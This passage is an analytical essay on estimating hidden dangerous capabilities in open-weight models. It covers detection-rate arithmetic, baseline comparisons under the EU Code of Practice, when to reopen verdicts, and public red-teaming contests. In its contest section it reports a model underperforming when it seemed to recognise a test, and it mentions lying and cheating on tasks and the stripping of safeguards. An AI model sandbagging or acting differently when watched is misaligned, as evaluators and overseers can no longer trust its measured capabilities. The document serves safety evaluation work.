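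The bigger danger is that the rates are wrong. Testers can measure their detection rate only on abilities they already know about, such as ones a colleague has planted. Suppose that in half of the 200 models, the capability appears only with a scaffold that neither the public nor the testers have. The 30% and 80% then apply only to the other 100 models. The public exposes 30, the testers find 56 of the remaining 70, and 14 are left. Adding the 100 that neither search could reach gives 114 of 914 models, or about 12.5%.

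More searching of the same kind would hardly help. Even if the public and the testers found every capability within their reach, the probability would still be 100 in 900, or about 11%. In general, if b is the share of capabilities that neither search can reach, and q₁ and q₂ are the two detection rates for the rest, the chance that both searches miss a capability is

b + (1 − b)(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

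Nobody can measure b directly, because it depends on methods that nobody has tried, but an analyst can repeat the calculation with several values. In this example, the probability is 3.4% if b is zero, 5.3% if it is 10%, and 12.5% if it is 50%. Testers can reduce b by using tools that the public lacks, or by fine-tuning the model on the hazardous task, which few users do.

### Which capabilities public use can reveal

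Public use deserves more weight as evidence about some capabilities than about others. The table starts from a 20% chance, in every case, that the model has the capability. The values of q, the chance that a year of public use would expose the capability if the model has it, are assumptions.

| Capability | Who could reveal it | q | Suspicion after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing persuasive phishing emails | Almost any user | 95% | 1.2% |
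| Explaining a security flaw in a given piece of code | Many programmers and security researchers | 70% | 7.0% |
| Building an exploit for a known browser flaw | Professional exploit writers with a computing budget | 30% | 15% |
| Giving correct practical help with a dangerous pathogen | Trained biologists, few of whom could lawfully test it or would publish the result | 5% | 19% |
| Hacking that appears only after large-scale post-training | States and large companies | 2% | 20% |

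Rare skill, high cost and secrecy each lower q. It is low in the pathogen case mainly because of skill and secrecy, and in the last case because of cost. In those two rows, a year without reported discoveries is almost no evidence, so the estimate has to come from deliberate testing.

Z.ai and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI jointly produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It similarly divides the people who might misuse a model into ordinary users, skilled developers who can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. Most of the public record comes from ordinary users, so it is mainly evidence about what they can do.

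The groups also affect one another. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to run. A capability can therefore move up the table as soon as the modified version is released, and a year without reports before then is weak evidence about that version.

### Existing models as the baseline

Developers often ask how much releasing a new model would add to the risk from models that people can already download, instead of estimating the absolute probability that the new model is dangerous.

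Thinking Machines took this approach with Inkling, an open-weight model it launched on 15 July 2026 (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026). The company explains in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) that Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the main question was whether its weights would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to bring out its worst-case capabilities. In the company's own tests, Inkling performed in line with other open-weight models. Thinking Machines called this kind of finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling might make existing harmful abilities easier to use.

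Meta compared its Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model for writing code, with three popular open-weight models. The table gives the hacking results from *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), where a task counts as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

| Tasks solved | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking challenges | 10 | 10 | 7 | 11 |
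| Hack The Box, 10 machines to break into | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta's own exploit-writing tasks, 12 in total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

CWM also did no better than the other three overall in chemistry and biology. Meta concluded that it posed no additional frontier risks and released the weights.

The comparison is fair, but the tests could miss the same capabilities in all four models. Each model had only two basic tools and 15 minutes per attempt at the hacking tasks. Meta did no malicious fine-tuning because it assumed an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. None of the models broke into a Hack The Box machine, so the results can't show which would succeed first with a better scaffold. Meta acknowledges that its simple tools may have led it to underestimate the models, and says it intends to try fine-tuning in future.

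The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, includes a version of the baseline approach. The European Commission says that the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer can skip independent external evaluation of a particular risk if it classifies its new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for that risk. To do this, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from negligible or harmless differences), and the developer must know of nothing else that would materially raise the risk. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example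 of a company that trains three sizes of a model at once and has already shown that the largest is safe.

A reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
2. The developer of the new model knows enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards.
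3. There are "no other reasonable grounds to believe" that its risks are unacceptable.

An older model can therefore qualify without the full assessment if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason for concern. This exception is close to the no-report argument, but it matters less every month because few advanced models now score as low as one from mid-2025. Newer reference models need the full assessment, which should stop developers from building a long chain in which each model is judged safe because it resembles the one before.

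There is a strong case for judging a model by the risk it adds, because withholding it prevents harm only if attackers can't do the same thing with another model. The Code applies this reasoning to theft too, by exempting a model from its security requirements if a more capable one can already be downloaded. Added risk is also easier to measure. A poor scaffold lowers the scores of both models, so the difference between them may be more accurate than either score.

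The main objection is that the baseline may never have been shown to be safe. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for judging gpt-oss against existing models, because that standard is "a moving target". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. Meta's baseline for CWM has the same problem. Wallace and colleagues had studied the worst that gpt-oss-120b could do, but in July 2025 Özcan and colleagues noted that Meta had published no assessment of its latest open-weight models against its own safety framework. Anyone calling such a baseline safe would be relying partly on people having used the models without an obvious disaster.

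The argument from added risk still holds despite this objection, because it doesn't depend on the baseline being safe. If Llama 4 Maverick and CWM share an undiscovered dangerous capability, attackers gain little from having CWM as well. But the argument doesn't show that CWM is safe. If a year of public use without incident leaves a 15% chance that Maverick has a dangerous capability, matching test scores give no reason to put CWM's chance any lower.

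A new model can add risk even when its scores match an older model's. It may be cheaper to run, easier to fine-tune, or have a hidden ability that the older one lacks. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase. Such training can pass on abilities, so two related models may share some that neither developer has tested for. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* treats measuring both worst-case and added risk as an open problem.

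Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose that each release raises the success rate on a hazardous task by a tenth of its current value, too little for a typical test to detect. After ten releases, the rate is about 2.6 times as high, although every developer honestly reported no material change. Tse and colleagues warn of this and recommend periodic reviews of the overall trend. A simple safeguard would be to compare every new model with a fixed older model as well as with the most recent previous one.

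### When to reopen a verdict

The EU's Code requires developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold. They must also update the case if something materially undermines it, such as further post-training, new tools, more computing per task, a serious incident involving a similar model, or better methods of evaluation. Tse and colleagues propose "delta evaluation triggers", under which a developer retests the affected parts after any material change to the training, the tools or the form of release. Outsiders make many of these changes to open-weight models, so somebody has to watch for them.

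| Event | What it changes in the calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new scaffold | Brings some of the unreachable share b within reach | Niels Provos's harness for finding zero-days |
| A new training method | Does the same for fine-tuned versions | The 1,000 examples that improved Qwen2.5's mathematics |
| Cheaper computing | Raises the number of attempts an attacker can afford | A tenfold fall in price, as below |
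| A sibling model with higher scores | Raises the starting probability | GLM-5.3, two months after GLM-5.2 |
| A first incident | Raises the odds, by an amount that depends on how clearly the model was responsible | An unexplained attack, as below |

Cheaper computing can overturn a judgement even if the model and the method stay the same. Suppose a model builds a working exploit once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt costs $20. An attacker with $6,000 can make 300 attempts and has about a 26% chance of success. If the price falls to $2, the same $6,000 buys 3,000 attempts and the chance rises to about 95%.

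Even an inconclusive incident should change the estimate. If investigators find an attack that is four times as likely if the model has the capability as if it lacks it, the 3.4% estimate rises to about 12%. If they recover logs of the model building the exploit, they have established that it has the capability, and people should also raise their estimates for related models.

A verdict also needs an expiry date, in case nobody notices the event that should have reopened it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that someone invents a method that gives the model the capability. If nobody tests the model again, a probability of 3.4% grows to about 9% in six months and 14% in a year, which is almost as high as the estimate from public use alone. The 1% is an assumption, but any such rate can be used to calculate when the old estimate stops being good enough.

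For the V8 claim in the first section, a verdict on a hypothetical model might read:

> As of 1 December 2026, we think there is a 3% to 13% chance that three professional exploit writers with $10,000 could get this model to build a complete V8 exploit in at least 1% of attempts. We started at 20% and lowered our estimate because neither a year of public use nor our own search found this capability. We assumed that, if the model had it, public use had a 30% chance of exposing it and our search had an 80% chance. The top of the range assumes that half of such capabilities need tools that neither we nor the public have. We did not fine-tune the model on exploits. This estimate expires on 1 June 2027, or sooner if a better scaffold appears, computing becomes much cheaper, a related model scores higher, or someone links the model to an attack.

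Readers can replace any number they disagree with. For example, assuming that public use had only a 5% chance of exposing the capability raises the low end from 3.4% to 4.5%, so that figure has little effect on the estimate once a good search exists.

Six months may be too long for a judgement about the strongest models to stand. Under the Code, developers should update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and they have six months to replace a reference model that loses its status. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2, so the events in the table matter more than elapsed time in deciding when a judgement expires.

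Revising a judgement about a model can't recall weights that have already been released. Tse and colleagues accept that if a released model turns out to pose an unacceptable risk, the response has to come from others. Software makers can release patches quickly, hosting companies can restrict the model, and other developers can stop using it as a baseline.

### Making public search count

People outside the laboratories can provide much better evidence if someone organises their search and records it. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, offering a $500,000 prize pool (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*). Infosecurity Magazine reported that participants could submit up to five distinct problems with a detailed, reproducible report.

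The challenge attracted over 5,900 participants, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) by MCML, a German research centre whose team reached the top 20. It received more than 600 submissions, according to *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* by Durner, one of the presenters. That is roughly one submission for every ten participants, so even in a paid contest, the number of sign-ups greatly overstates the number of finished attempts.

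The entrants found weaknesses in the model. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025) reports that the model could get stuck repeating its own reasoning, and that it behaved unpredictably when a prompt mixed permitted and forbidden rules. Durner presented cases where the model underperformed when it seemed to recognise a test. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, drew attention to the agent systems people build on the model, which testers can miss if they examine the model alone.

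This is weak evidence about the most the model can do in hacking or biology, because OpenAI had asked for examples of unwanted behaviour such as lying and cheating on tasks. The published results also list successes without counting failures, so we can't apply the rule of three to them or work out how hard anyone looked for a problem that no entry mentions.

With a log of attempts, we can estimate an upper limit on how often they succeed. In a month-long contest run by the security company Gray Swan with the UK's AI Security Institute in spring 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 language models to carry out 44 harmful actions, and 62,000 attempts succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). That is an average of about 1,860 attempts for each combination of model and action. If a combination with that many attempts had no successes, the rule of three would put its success rate below about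 0.16%, although the true limit would be higher because people copy one another's prompts.

A log should also record the method, the tools and the money spent on each attempt. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes 20-hour automated searches of gpt-oss-20b. The standard methods soon stopped finding new weaknesses, but a method that varied its prompts more kept finding them. Someone who saw only the standard methods' results could have concluded that few weaknesses were left.

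Planted targets show whether a search was working. The US defence research agency DARPA used them in its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built AI systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the organisers hid flaws in real open-source projects and gave credit for genuine flaws they hadn't known about. *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, reports that one team's system appears to have failed silently on every challenge from one Java project while still signalling that it was running. Without planted flaws, an observer might have concluded that the code had no flaws to find.

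The organisers of a bounty for dangerous capabilities could do the same by including tasks they know the model can do with an unpublished method. If participants solved 12 of 20, the detection rate for similar abilities would be about 60%, and a search that found nothing else would lower a 20% probability that the model has another such ability to about 9%.

Such a bounty could be fairly cheap. The hypothetical year of public use provided as much evidence as 100 fully reported attempts. A group of 100 skilled participants who had to report every result could match that with one attempt each. Split among them, Gray Swan's prize money would come to about $1,700 per person, which is probably too little for a professional exploit writer but gives a rough idea of the cost. The organisers would have to pay for documented failures too, or participants would abandon hard tasks and leave no record.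 For biology, they would also have to vet participants and keep the reports confidential.

They would also need a way to check the results. *Misalignment Bounty* (2025) describes a contest in which each entrant submitted a prompt and a self-contained test environment. The organisers reran every entry, used a language model to pick out likely cases, and examined each of these by hand. They caution that entrants could refine an entry until it passed, so the results don't show how often a model misbehaves unprompted. That matters less when the aim is to learn the most a model can do, because attackers will refine their attempts too.

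Developers can log the search more easily if they delay releasing the weights. Thinking Machines describes a stage in which users fine-tune a model on the company's servers, where the company can monitor use and withdraw access. A developer could count the serious attempts in that stage and see which succeeded, but could do neither after it published the weights. That opportunity was limited with Inkling because the weights and the fine-tuning service were both available at launch.

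After release, the developer depends on what other people tell it. The Code's examples of monitoring methods include bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels and public leaderboards. The Code also bars developers from retaliating against the independent evaluators they give access to, provided the evaluators follow certain rules. Developers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The deadlines for reporting incidents are short, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, but they run from when the developer learns that its model was involved, which may never happen if the model is on somebody else's computer.

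Tse and colleagues suggest that developers could raise the capability thresholds for open release over time if the community proves good at identifying threats. They concede that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are underdeveloped. A developer who wants to raise a threshold should therefore have to show how many serious attempts people made and what share of the planted targets they found.
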